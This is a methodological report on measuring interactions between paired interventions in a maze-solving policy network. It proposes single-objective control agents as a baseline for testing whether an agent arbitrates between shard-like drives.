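# Single-objective control agents as a baseline for interaction between interventions on a neural network

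## Why interaction between two interventions needs a baseline

A single-objective control agent is a neural network that experimenters train toward one goal so they can compare it with a network they suspect of having several. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a trained agent pursues a single objective or, according to shard theory, has separate drives that grow stronger or weaker with the situation. To test which account fits a given agent, experimenters can change two things inside the network and check whether the combined effect is what they would expect from each change alone. A mismatch could mean that drives inside the agent are competing, but neural networks produce such mismatches for many other reasons. Control agents are meant to show how much mismatch to expect when there is only one goal.

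### From an image to a move

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network that steers a cartoon mouse through a maze, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined its internals in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. At each time step, the network receives a small color image of the maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, right, down, left, or staying put. It is called a policy network because it implements a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions.

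The network learned to solve mazes by reinforcement learning rather than from hand-written rules. In reinforcement learning, a program gives a numerical reward when something desirable happens. The mouse received a reward of +10 for reaching a piece of cheese, and the training algorithm adjusted the network's 3.5 million parameters to make the actions that had led to reward more likely. After training, the parameters stay fixed and the reward has no further effect on what the mouse does.

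Between the image and the move, the network computes one layer of numbers after another. These intermediate numbers are its activations; the layer where Mini and colleagues made their edits has 32,768 of them. The last layer gives each action a score, or logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

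P(action *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where *z*ᵢ is the logit of action *i*. Raising one logit therefore takes probability away from every other action. Alex Turner, who supervised the maze project, illustrates the result with a square where the mouse goes right with probability 0.7, goes left or stays put with probability 0.1 each, and goes down or up with probabilities of 0.07 and 0.03. When only two options are in play, all that matters is the difference between their logits, which equals the logarithm of the odds. A difference of 0 means even chances, and a difference of 2 means about 88% for the favored option.

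An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's inputs, activations or units, made to see how behavior changes. Examples include moving the cheese, which changes the input, switching off a unit, and adding a steering vector. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that experimenters add to change what the network does. Turner illustrates this with an imaginary network that has only two activations. Subtracting its activations in a maze without cheese, (0, 2), from those in the same maze with cheese, (1, 3), gives the "cheese vector," (1, 1). In the real network, subtracting the corresponding vector during later moves often makes the mouse nearly ignore the cheese.

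Researchers use the same method on language models. They collect pairs of texts, one showing a behavior and one not, average the difference in activations, and add that average to the model's activations, at a chosen strength, while it writes. The method is unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats its failures as clues to where a network's representation of a behavior departs from a single direction, for instance because it is entangled with something else or changes with context.

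### One objective or several drives

Economists and game theorists have long described an agent as a maximizer of utility. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) gives a modern version of this description, in which the agent has a model of how its actions affect the world, a utility function that assigns a number to each possible course of events, and a policy that maximizes the expected value of that number. Part of the reason to expect a trained network to fit this description is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if an agent can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, and satisfies two further conditions on how its preferences respond to changes in probability, then it chooses as an expected-utility maximizer would. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that brings it back to what it started with, leaving it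 poorer, so competition may weed out such agents. Reinforcement learning also pushes networks toward maximizing utility, because the reward function is already a numerical objective.

A trained network may have a different objective from the one it was trained on. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent could learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and only a maze with blue doors would show which. Either way, it would have one objective. They focus on networks that search internally through possible plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the network. In a footnote, they say they assume such search gives enough structure to expect a coherent objective, and that this assumption needs more work.

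Shard theorists doubt that one coherent objective is the natural place to start. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022, first as an account of people. CHAI's notice *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes the claim that human values are influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. For example, when a friend smiles, the brain's reward circuitry fires and strengthens the thoughts that led to the meeting, so they have more influence in similar situations.

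David Udell's overview of the same year, *Shard Theory*, explains the mechanism using the example of a baby and a lollipop. The baby moves at random until one movement happens to bring a lollipop to its tongue, and the reward strengthens the computations that were active just before. The baby is then more likely to make the same reaching movement when it sees a bright red disk. After many such rewards, these computations link up into larger ones called shards, which Udell identifies with subcircuits of a neural network. A small shard may be just a trigger and a fixed response, while Udell models large shards as parties to a negotiation.

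The theory usually describes active shards as "bidding" for plans. This is a metaphor for an effect of training. A circuit that made certain plans more likely, and was reinforced when those plans succeeded, continues to make them more likely. Early statements of the theory did not specify what form the bids take or how they combine into an action. They also gave no procedure for finding shards in a network, which is one reason to look for indirect signs of them.

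In this report, "drive" is a more neutral word for a learned influence that pushes behavior toward one kind of outcome and whose strength can vary with context. A shard-like agent is one whose behavior is best described by several drives. The introduction to Pope's interview on the podcast AXRP (2023) raises the question of whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires."

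The shard and single-objective descriptions of an agent overlap. Udell regards shards as what a utility function looks like when it has to fit inside a limited network, and expects that perfectly negotiated shards would behave much like the maximizer of one blended utility. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that a fixed function can combine several drives into a single number, and that weights which change with context can be absorbed into the description of the agent's situation. An observer who sees only behavior can therefore keep finding single objectives that fit, even if some are silly. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap maximizes the objective of acting like a bottle cap. Behavior alone is thus poor evidence for choosing between the two descriptions, which makes interventions on the network's internals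 attractive.

### Measuring an interaction

Let A and B be two interventions, and let Y be some measure of behavior. The experimenter records Y four times from the same starting situation: with neither intervention, with A alone, with B alone, and with both. The interaction is

I = Y(AB) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(0)

The interaction I between two interventions is their combined effect minus the sum of their separate effects, where each effect is a change from the baseline Y(0). If I is zero, the interventions are additive. Whether they are additive can depend on the scale of Y, so anyone who reports an interaction has to name the scale.

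Suppose the mouse stands at a fork, with cheese down one path and the top-right corner of the maze down the other. Y is the log odds of taking the cheese path. Intervention A subtracts the cheese vector, and intervention B adds a vector that draws the mouse toward the corner. The figures are invented:

| Condition | Log odds of the cheese path | Chance of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, Y(0) | 2.0 | 88% |
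| A alone, Y(A) | 0.5 | 62% |
| B alone, Y(B) | 1.0 | 73% |
| Both, Y(AB) | 0.0 | 50% |

A alone lowers the log odds by 1.5, and B alone lowers them by 1.0. If the effects were additive, A and B together would lower the log odds by 2.5, to −0.5. Together they actually lower them by 2.0, to 0.0, and the formula gives the shortfall as I = 0.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 + 2.0 = 0.5.

The same number measures the change in A's effect, which is a reduction of 1.5 without B and 1.0 with B. It also measures the change in B's effect, which is a reduction of 1.0 without A and 0.5 with A. Because the contrast is symmetric, it cannot show which intervention altered the effect of the other.

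### From interaction to arbitration

One possible explanation for the table is arbitration, a learned process that raises or lowers one drive's influence on action according to the state of another. Suppose the agent has a cheese drive and a corner drive, and training has also produced a process that weakens the cheese drive's influence whenever the corner drive is strong. Intervention B strengthens the corner drive, so the process cuts the cheese drive's influence by a third. Intervention A acts on the cheese drive, so its effect also falls by a third, from 1.5 to 1.0.

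When interventions on two supposed drives interact, we can infer that the agent arbitrates between the drives only if nothing else could easily have produced the same four numbers. Ordinary features of neural networks can easily produce them. Evidence of arbitration would be valuable to shard theorists, because an agent with several drives and one body needs some way to settle how much each drive counts.

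Most networks, including the maze network, contain rectified linear units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose an agent's only goal is cheese, and one such unit carries all the evidence in favor of the cheese path, so that its output equals the log odds. The unit's input is 2.0. Steering vector A lowers that input by 1.5, and B lowers it by 1.0. Applied separately, they leave outputs of 0.5 and 1.0. Applied together, they lower the input to −0.5, so the output is 0. These numbers match the table, including the interaction of 0.5, even though this agent has no second drive to compete with the cheese drive.

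Spare capacity can also produce an interaction, and a larger one. Neural networks often have several pathways that can each produce a behavior, so when researchers disable one, another compensates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of how researchers test explanations of neural networks, gives this as one reason why removing a component can fail to change behavior. Suppose two pathways serve the same goal, and each is enough to hold the log odds of the cheese path at 2.0. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, but switching off both lowers the log odds to 0. The interaction is then 0 − 2 − 2 + 2 = −2.0, four times the size of the one in the table.

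Experience with real steering vectors gives little guidance on how much interaction to expect from such causes. According to *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), some earlier studies that added several vectors to a language model found destructive interference, others found mild success, and none isolated the cause. Turner asked why two vectors in a maze network had roughly additive effects, given how nonlinear the network is. Researchers differ in how much interaction they expect, so the size of a single interaction means very little by itself.

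### Null models and control agents

Other sciences handle this problem with a null model, which is a model of what the data would look like if the process under test were absent. A finding counts only to the extent that it differs from what the null model produces. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time identified brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the huge number of comparisons it made.

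The paper reproduces the effect in a neural network, using a version of the language model BERT that has random weights and so has learned nothing. The network processes 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple classifier trained on its activations still predicts, with some success, whether a sentence is favorable, because enough information about the words survives the random processing. A researcher who saw the same success in a trained BERT might have credited all of it to the training.

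The paper's basic recommendation is to run the same analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. That null model would be too weak for studying interaction between interventions. A randomly weighted policy has rectified linear units, but it cannot solve a maze, and it lacks any backup pathways and shared machinery that a network develops as it learns to. Almost any competent agent might therefore show a different amount of interaction, whether it had one goal or several. The paper also lists partially trained networks and task-preserving controls as possible nulls, and stresses that each is suited to a different question. Studying arbitration requires a control agent that is still competent but has no competing drives.

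A control agent provides the baseline. Experimenters train it toward one objective, with the same architecture and in the same environment as the test agent, which they suspect has several drives. "Control" is used here as in "control group" and does not refer to keeping AI systems under control. The experimenters apply the same pair of interventions to both kinds of agent and compute the interaction, I, for each on the same scale. The value of I in the control agents is the baseline interaction. Subtracting it from the value in the test agents gives the excess interaction, and only this excess can count as evidence of arbitration.

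If the test agents in the maze example average an interaction of 0.5 and the control agents average 0.4, the excess is 0.1, and most of the apparent competition between drives also appears in agents trained toward one goal. If the control agents average 0.05, nearly all of the 0.5 remains to be explained. One control agent would not be enough to tell these cases apart, because networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds (the random starting points of training) can differ a good deal. An interaction of 0.5 is unremarkable if single-objective agents range from 0 to 0.8. Even an interaction well outside that range could come either from arbitration or from some other difference between the two groups that the experimenters failed to remove.

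## What theory predicts for agents with one goal and with several

Some interaction between interventions comes from the nonlinear function that turns an agent's logits into probabilities, so it can occur without competing drives or unusual wiring. Researchers can calculate this interaction before training any control agents.

### The same interventions on two scales

Suppose an agent at a fork can take the cheese path or the corner path. Let *z* be the log odds of the cheese path. The probability of taking it is

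P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Intervention A adds 2 to *z*, intervention B adds 2, and the two together add 4. On the logit scale, the interaction is zero whatever the starting value of *z*. On the probability scale, it depends on where the agent starts:

| Starting logit | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
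| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 |

From a starting logit of −4, each intervention alone raises the chance of the cheese path by 10 percentage points and both together raise it by 48, so they seem to reinforce each other. From a starting logit of 0, each alone raises it by 38 points and both together again raise it by 48, so they seem to interfere with each other.

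The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* explains, for medical data, that a constant effect on the log odds changes the probability a lot when the logit is near zero and almost not at all when it is very high or very low. If an agent starts at −4, A moves it from the flat part of the curve to a steeper part, where B has a larger effect on the probability. An agent starting at 0 is already on the steepest part, so A moves it to a flatter one and B has less effect.

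This matters when experimenters compare two groups of agents. If the test agents start at 0 and the control agents at −4, the excess interaction in probability is −0.28 − 0.28 = −0.56. This difference comes entirely from how likely each group was to go for the cheese before the interventions, since A and B do exactly the same thing in both groups, but it could be mistaken for strong competition inside the test agents. Such a mismatch can easily arise, because an agent with several goals may well be less inclined toward any one of them than an agent trained on that goal alone.

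Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives three definitions of interaction for trials that test two treatments at once, based on differences in probability, ratios of probabilities and ratios of odds. For the row that starts at −4, the interaction is positive by the first definition, negative by the second and zero by the third. It is negative for ratios of probabilities because each intervention alone multiplies the probability by 6.6, so the two together would multiply it by 44 if there were no interaction, but they multiply it by only 28.

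Experimenters can read a neural network's logits directly from its last layer, and measuring interaction there removes the distortion in the table. However, a drive, if there is one, is earlier in the network, and the layers between it and the logits can distort its effect in ways nobody knows in advance.

### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Psychologists have the same difficulty with memory, which they can observe only through what people recall. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) described an invented experiment in which people appear to forget faster in one condition than in another when forgetting is measured by the probability of a correct answer. He drew four possible curves relating that probability to the quality of the stored information. For the same data, forgetting is faster in that condition under two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions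 under another, and slower under the last.

In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) call an interaction removable if some change of scale that keeps all the values in the same order would make it disappear. They give the example of a 100 km trip, where speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Their survey of the field found that, 33 years after Loftus's article, experimental psychologists were mostly unaware of the idea.

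Rescaling can remove any interaction except a crossover, in which one factor determines which of two conditions scores higher. For example, steering vector A might make the mouse more likely to take the cheese path without B and less likely with B. Loftus also counts cases where the lines on the graph touch without crossing, as they do when A has no effect unless B is present.

The interaction of 0.5 in the previous section's maze table is removable. If we leave log odds up to 1 unchanged and halve the amount by which any value exceeds 1, the starting log odds fall from 2.0 to 1.5, the other three values stay the same, and the interaction becomes 0.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 + 1.5 = 0.

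In contrast, no rescaling can remove the interaction in the agent with two backup pathways. Switching off the first pathway has no effect on any scale while the second is working, but has some effect on every scale once the second is off. Since this agent's only goal is cheese, an interaction that no rescaling can remove does not necessarily indicate a second goal.

A poor choice of scale also distorts the statistical analysis. Domingue (2022) warns that a regression model with the wrong assumptions about how an outcome is measured tends to show interactions that do not exist. More data would not fix this, because the model would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

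### Bliss and Loewe

Toxicologists and pharmacologists call a combined effect synergy when it is larger than additive and antagonism when it is smaller. They have no agreed definition of additive, and two of their most widely used null models start from opposite assumptions.

Bliss independence assumes that two chemicals act through unrelated mechanisms, so that the chance of escaping harm from both is the product of the chances of escaping each. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of harm from each chemical alone, the expected probability from both is

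*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂

Loewe additivity assumes that the chemicals act in the same way, so that a dose of one can replace an equivalent dose of the other. For two equally potent chemicals, one dose of each should do as much harm as a double dose of either.

Suppose one dose of either chemical damages 30% of cells and a double dose damages 80%. For one dose of each chemical together, Bliss independence predicts 51% and Loewe additivity predicts 80%. If the experimenter observes 65%, the chemicals show synergy by Bliss and antagonism by Loewe.

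This choice affects real results. Anceschi, Huayta and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Additivity of Lead and Benzo[a]pyrene-Induced Neurotoxicity in Caenorhabditis elegans Assays*, exposed worms to two pollutants, separately and together, and scored the damage to 7,558 neurons from 0 to 6. They fitted a flexible model of the joint effect and tested it against several null models, using 10,000 simulated datasets for each. Against an extended version of Loewe additivity, the p-value was 0.0002, meaning that a departure this large would almost never occur if that null were true. The p-value was 0.0006 against the Hand model, which adds the rates at which the two effects grow, but 0.0878 against Bliss independence, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Anceschi and colleagues still read the Bliss result as moderate evidence of synergy, since earlier work had found that Bliss independence makes synergy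 harder to detect when chemicals are only moderately effective.

They also use the sham combination principle, a simple check that a chemical combined with itself shows no interaction. A model that adds up separate effects fails this check whenever the relationship between dose and effect is curved. The probability scale fails it too. If A and B in the table of starting logits were the same steering vector added twice, that vector would appear to have an interaction of +0.28 with itself at a starting logit of −4.

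Neither null model transfers neatly to neural networks. Bliss independence fits two interventions that act on separate mechanisms, and Loewe additivity fits two that act on the same one, but whether the cheese and corner vectors act on separate mechanisms is in dispute. Control agents avoid part of this problem by supplying a measured baseline in place of a formula. The comparison still requires choosing a scale, because the two groups of agents may start from different points on it.

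### Trade-offs within a single utility function

A utility function can have several terms, and an agent that maximizes it must trade them off. Theories of hunger and thirst provide a good example. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* treats the body's needs as dimensions of a space, with an ideal state at one point, and defines reward by how well an outcome restores the body's balance. *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* calculates the distance from the ideal by raising the shortfall in each need to a power, adding the results and taking a root. With squares and a square root, this is ordinary distance. The paper calls this formula a "drive function," and it is a single objective that covers all the needs.

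An animal that is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of salt is √(9 + 16) = 5 units from its ideal state. Drinking its fill reduces the distance to 4, for a reward of 1. For an animal that lacks only water, the same drink reduces the distance from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. The salt deficit therefore cuts the reward for drinking to a third, and an observer could easily conclude that a salt drive was suppressing a water drive.

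The interaction is also large. Supplying the water improves the animal's state by 1, supplying the salt improves it by 2, and supplying both improves it by 5, so the interaction is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. If the distance were the sum of the shortfalls, the interaction would be zero. The size of the interaction depends on the shape of the utility function, not on the number of drives.

An agent trained on a plain sum of rewards can still look as if it has competing drives. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues studied agents whose reward was a sum of several components. One was a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course, which gained reward for moving forward and lost it for falling, among other things. They trained the agent to predict the future total of each component separately, then measured each component's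 influence, meaning how much the agent's choice of action would change without it.

During one run, forward progress influenced the robot's actions more than the penalty for falling did, except at two points. The first was when the robot was in danger of falling into a pit, and forward progress became the stronger influence again once it steadied itself. The second was when it could no longer advance, and avoiding a fall became the main influence. The agent was maximizing one fixed sum throughout, even though these shifts look very much like what shard theory describes, where influences grow and shrink with the situation.

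Their illustration of how influence works also shows how an interaction can arise. A component may have little influence because a stronger one outweighs it. Removing the weaker component alone then changes almost nothing, but removing it after the stronger one has gone changes the action a great deal. The components' values add up exactly, so the nonadditivity comes from choosing the best action, which every competent agent has to do.

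### Q-decomposition

It is also possible to build an agent that has several goals by design. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a simple way to do it:

1. Each of several learners, or subagents, has its own reward function. In the maze, one might receive reward for cheese and another for reaching the corner.
2. Each learner estimates a Q-value for every available action, which is the total future reward of its own kind to expect after that action. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ for each time step.
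3. A central component receives all the Q-values, adds them up for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

Russell and Zimdars call the central component an arbitrator, but it only adds, which is not arbitration in the sense of the previous section.

The total can be exactly the value function of one unified agent. Write *Q*ᵢ for the Q-value of learner *i* in state *s* for action *a*, and π for the policy that the agent follows afterwards. If the overall reward is the sum of the learners' rewards and all of them use the same discount factor, then

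*Q*^π(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ^π(*s*, *a*)

MacGlashan and colleagues prove this from the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The result holds for any policy, good or bad, provided every learner evaluates the policy the whole agent follows.

This condition is easy to break because each learner has to assume something about the agent's next action. With the Sarsa algorithm, a learner updates its estimates using the action the whole agent takes next, whereas with Q-learning it uses the action that would be best for its own reward. Russell and Zimdars found that local Sarsa leads to a globally optimal policy but local Q-learning does not.

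Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference with two equations. Let *r* be the total immediate reward, and let *s*′ and *a*′ be the next state and action. If every learner assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest total, the summed value *Q* satisfies

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ max over *a*′ of Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*′)]

This is the standard equation for the optimal value function of a single agent, and it has only one solution. The decomposed agent therefore values every action exactly as a unified agent would. If each learner instead assumes that its own favorite action comes next, the maximum moves inside the sum:

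*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ Σᵢ max over *a*′ of *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*′)]

Each learner is now counting on a different next action, although the agent can take only one.

Suppose an agent can go to goal 1, go to goal 2 or stay put. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 to that goal's learner and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going to either goal has a total value of 1. Staying put is worth 0.9 to each learner, because each learner's value is calculated as if the agent will go to that learner's goal on the next step. The total is 1.8, so the agent stays put, and it does the same on every later step. A unified agent can collect only one of the rewards, so it would value staying at 0.9 at most and go to a goal immediately. Laroche and colleagues saw the same problem in a game like Pac-Man, where an agent with one learner per fruit position went to the middle of the maze and stayed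 there until a ghost came close.

The summed values are also not guaranteed to equal the unified agent's values when a learner sees only part of the situation, because such a learner cannot always predict what the whole agent will do. However, *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that in one-step problems even separately optimal values add up correctly, because there is no next action to misjudge.

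Some training methods also change how reward components add up. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) analyzes GRPO, a method for training language models that compares each answer's reward with the rewards for a group of other answers and divides by the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation of a total generally differs from the total of the standard deviations, so training on a combined reward differs from applying the method to each component separately, though only slightly when the components are nearly independent.

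If an agent built by Q-decomposition uses the summed Q-values as logits, two interventions that each change a different learner should show zero interaction in log odds. Suppose the cheese learner favors the cheese path by 3.0 and the corner learner favors the other path by 1.0, so the log odds of taking the cheese path are 2.0. Intervention A alone halves the cheese learner's preference, which lowers the log odds to 0.5. Intervention B alone doubles the corner learner's preference, which lowers them to 1.0. Both together give 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, so the interaction is −0.5 − 0.5 − 1.0 + 2.0 = 0.

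This agent has two separate learners, each with its own goal. It is a clear case of several drives, yet it is perfectly additive. It would still be additive if the learners made the mistake that keeps an agent stuck between two goals, because the central component would only add up their outputs.

Other ways of combining learners do produce interaction. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) ranks tasks by priority. The top task limits the agent to actions whose value is close enough to the best available, and lower tasks affect only the choice among those. If reaching the corner has priority, weakening the cheese drive has its full effect on the choice when the two paths are almost equally good for reaching the corner. It has no effect when the cheese path is clearly worse, because that path is already ruled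 out.

### What arbitration should look like

Interaction can therefore occur in an agent that doesn't have several drives, and subtracting a baseline helps correct for this. But several drives can also exist without interacting, which the baseline doesn't address. Finding no excess interaction would therefore count against arbitration between the drives under study, but would leave open whether the agent had several drives.

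Joint interventions are still worth making, because they can reveal connections that single interventions miss. Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025), in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, construct two systems that respond identically whenever an experimenter changes one variable at a time. In both, a first switch affects the output through a second switch, but in one system the first switch also affects the output directly. Turning off the first switch turns off the second, so the output stays off in both systems. The difference appears only when the experimenter turns the first switch off and forces the second one on. The systems differ in their connections, though, and neither has goals.

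To get from connections to arbitration, we need a more specific prediction than "some interaction." Let *a* be the strength of the cheese drive, *b* the strength of the corner drive, and *g*(*b*) the fraction of the cheese drive's strength that reaches the action. A simple model of arbitration is

*z* = *g*(*b*) × *a* − *b*

If A lowers *a* by an amount *d*, and B raises the corner drive from *b* to *b*′, the interaction is

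I = *d* × [*g*(*b*) − *g*(*b*′)]

When *g* is constant, this is Q-decomposition and I is zero. When a stronger corner drive suppresses the cheese drive, I is positive, and when it amplifies the cheese drive, I is negative. In the earlier maze example, *d* was 1.5 and B cut the fraction from 1 to 2/3, so I was 0.5.

The sign of I alone is weak evidence. Reversing A so that it strengthens the cheese drive makes I negative in this model, but small interventions on almost any smooth curve would show the same reversal. Varying the strength of A is more informative. The arbitrating agent and the single-goal agent with a rectified linear unit gave identical numbers for the stronger version of A, but they differ when A is weakened so that it lowers the log odds by only 0.6. Under arbitration, B still removes a third of A's effect, so the interaction is 0.2. In the single-goal agent, applying both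 interventions lowers the unit's input from 2.0 to 0.4, which is still above zero, so there is no interaction.

An experimenter could also tell these explanations apart by comparing two mazes in which the mouse has the same starting log odds for different reasons. For example, one maze could have nearby cheese and a strong pull toward the corner, and the other distant cheese and a weak pull. If the interaction comes only from a bend in the final output curve, and each intervention alone has the same effect in both mazes, then the interaction must also be the same in both. Under arbitration, the interaction can differ between the mazes because it depends on how strong the corner drive already is. A system of vetoes would show no interaction until the rival drive crosses a threshold, and complete suppression beyond it.

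These patterns could rule out a bent output curve as the explanation, but a single utility function like the one for water and salt could reproduce many of them. In that function, the value of one thing also depends on the state of another, and the dependence has the same sign as suppression would. Rietz and colleagues show that their system of vetoes is equivalent to maximizing a single reward function. The meaning of excess interaction therefore depends on the control agents' objective. Agents trained only to get cheese have nothing to trade off against it, so a comparison with them would count ordinary trade-offs as arbitration. Agents trained on one blended reward for cheese and the corner would include those trade-offs in the baseline, but they might also learn the arbitration that the experiment is meant to detect.

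## How the control experiment would be run and analysed

The meaning of an excess can depend on which kind of control agent it is measured against, so the experiment needs several comparison groups, or arms. The design is a proposal, and no published study appears to have run it in full.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closest to this experiment. Brown and Young trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained copies of each agent for a second stage, which gave 96 more agents with the same architecture. In 276 test settings, each with a different pair of objects, they recorded which object each agent reached first. They gave every object a score, so that the difference between two scores is the log odds of choosing one object over the other. The scores correctly predicted the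 preferred object in about 90% of held-out pairs. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, which makes the two-stage agents plausible candidates for having several drives. But Brown and Young trained each agent from a single seed and made no paired interventions inside the networks, so their data contain no interactions to compare.

### The arms

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built an environment that would suit the experiment. A mouse in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the experimenters choose how often the cheese is somewhere other than the top-left corner. If the cheese is nearly always in that corner, the mouse can earn almost all the reward by heading there and ignoring the cheese. An agent trained this way may end up with a drive to reach the cheese,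 a drive to reach the corner, or both.

| Arm | Reward | Cheese during training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test agents | Cheese | Usually in the corner | May have learned both drives |
| Cheese-only controls | Cheese | Anywhere | Baseline for one goal |
| Corner-only controls | Corner | Anywhere | Baseline for the other goal |
| Blended controls | Fixed sum for cheese and corner | Anywhere | Baseline that includes ordinary trade-offs |
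| Known arbiters | Same as blended | Anywhere | Check that the measure can detect arbitration |

Under standard training, the agents of Abdel Sadek and colleagues favored the corner over the cheese until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese outside the corner. In a second environment, where a dish took the place of the corner, 1% was enough. Agents trained with a very low or very high share of such mazes may have only one drive, so a team would tune the test agents by training a pilot batch across a range of shares and looking for one at which the mouse sometimes goes for the cheese and sometimes for the corner.

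In the control arms the cheese can be anywhere, so agents can't rely on finding it in the corner. This matters even for the blended arm, which rewards both goals. If the cheese were usually in the corner, a blended agent could collect both rewards by going there and would rarely have to weigh one against the other.

The team also has to confirm that each control agent pursues the goal it was meant to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put their agents in mazes where the cheese and the corner were apart and calculated how well each agent did on each goal. They also moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, which showed where an agent stopped going after it. A cheese-only agent that fails such a test does not belong in the baseline, but the team should set the pass mark before seeing any interactions, so that it can't drop networks that give inconvenient results.

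The choice of control can change how a result is interpreted. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents with and without memory to pick up a ball in a small grid world, and the agents with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often. This gap did not isolate the value of memory, because the networks also differed in size and only the ones with memory could track how much time was left. In a second round, agents with memory succeeded in 95.0% of episodes and a memory-free network of the same size in 65.1%. Matching for size alone would still have made the gap look like the value of memory, but giving the memory-free network the time step as an extra input raised its success rate to 91.7%.

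In the last arm, experimenters would build the arbiter into the agent themselves. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) provides a template. Its agent has four small controllers, for stabilizing, avoiding, approaching and exploring, each of which outputs a proposed movement and a priority. The agent converts the priorities into weights with a softmax and uses them to combine the four proposals, so raising one controller's priority lowers the weight of all the others. Staples kept the agent close in size to the two ordinary networks used for comparison, at about 476,000 parameters against 438,000 and 464,000.

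A maze version would have a cheese controller and a corner controller, each with its own logits. Since the team can read the arbiter's weights, it can calculate how much interaction the arbiter should produce and check whether the measurement recovers that amount. The team can also freeze the weights to check that the measurement finds no interaction when there is none. As with Q-decomposition, the interaction in log odds should then be zero if each intervention acts on only one controller. The modular agent in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) is additive in this way, since it sums the Q-values of four networks, each trained on the reward for a different need.

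Researchers who study the internals of language models already test their methods on networks whose workings they know. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), for example, uses ten partly synthetic tasks with known computations. But planted mechanisms can be unrealistically easy to find. Staples's training penalized evenly spread weights, so one controller had nearly all the control at any moment. An arbiter that shared control more evenly would be harder to detect.

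The training method used to plant a behavior can also affect how easily interventions reveal it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models odd habits, such as bringing up submarines in any military conversation. They kept each habit about equally strong across methods, yet steering and three other techniques revealed it far more easily in some models than in others. The arbiter arm should therefore include weak arbiters as well as strong ones. Training ordinary networks to imitate the arbiter agents would remove the difference in architecture, but the team could no longer be certain that the networks were arbitrating internally.

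### What to fix before training

Before training begins, the team writes down the scale, the mazes, the intervention recipe, the number of networks and the predicted direction of arbitration's effect. Reveron-Fonseca set a good example by listing every run in a plan before its results existed. The final comparison used 64 new mazes. The software kept them sealed until the analysis was fixed and prevented them from being reopened for a different analysis.

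A natural scale is the log odds at a fork, which is the logit of the move toward the cheese minus the logit of the move toward the corner. This avoids the distortion that probabilities introduce, but not distortion from earlier layers. Neither path at the fork should be heavily favored before the intervention, since an intervention can do little to change the behavior of an agent that is nearly certain.

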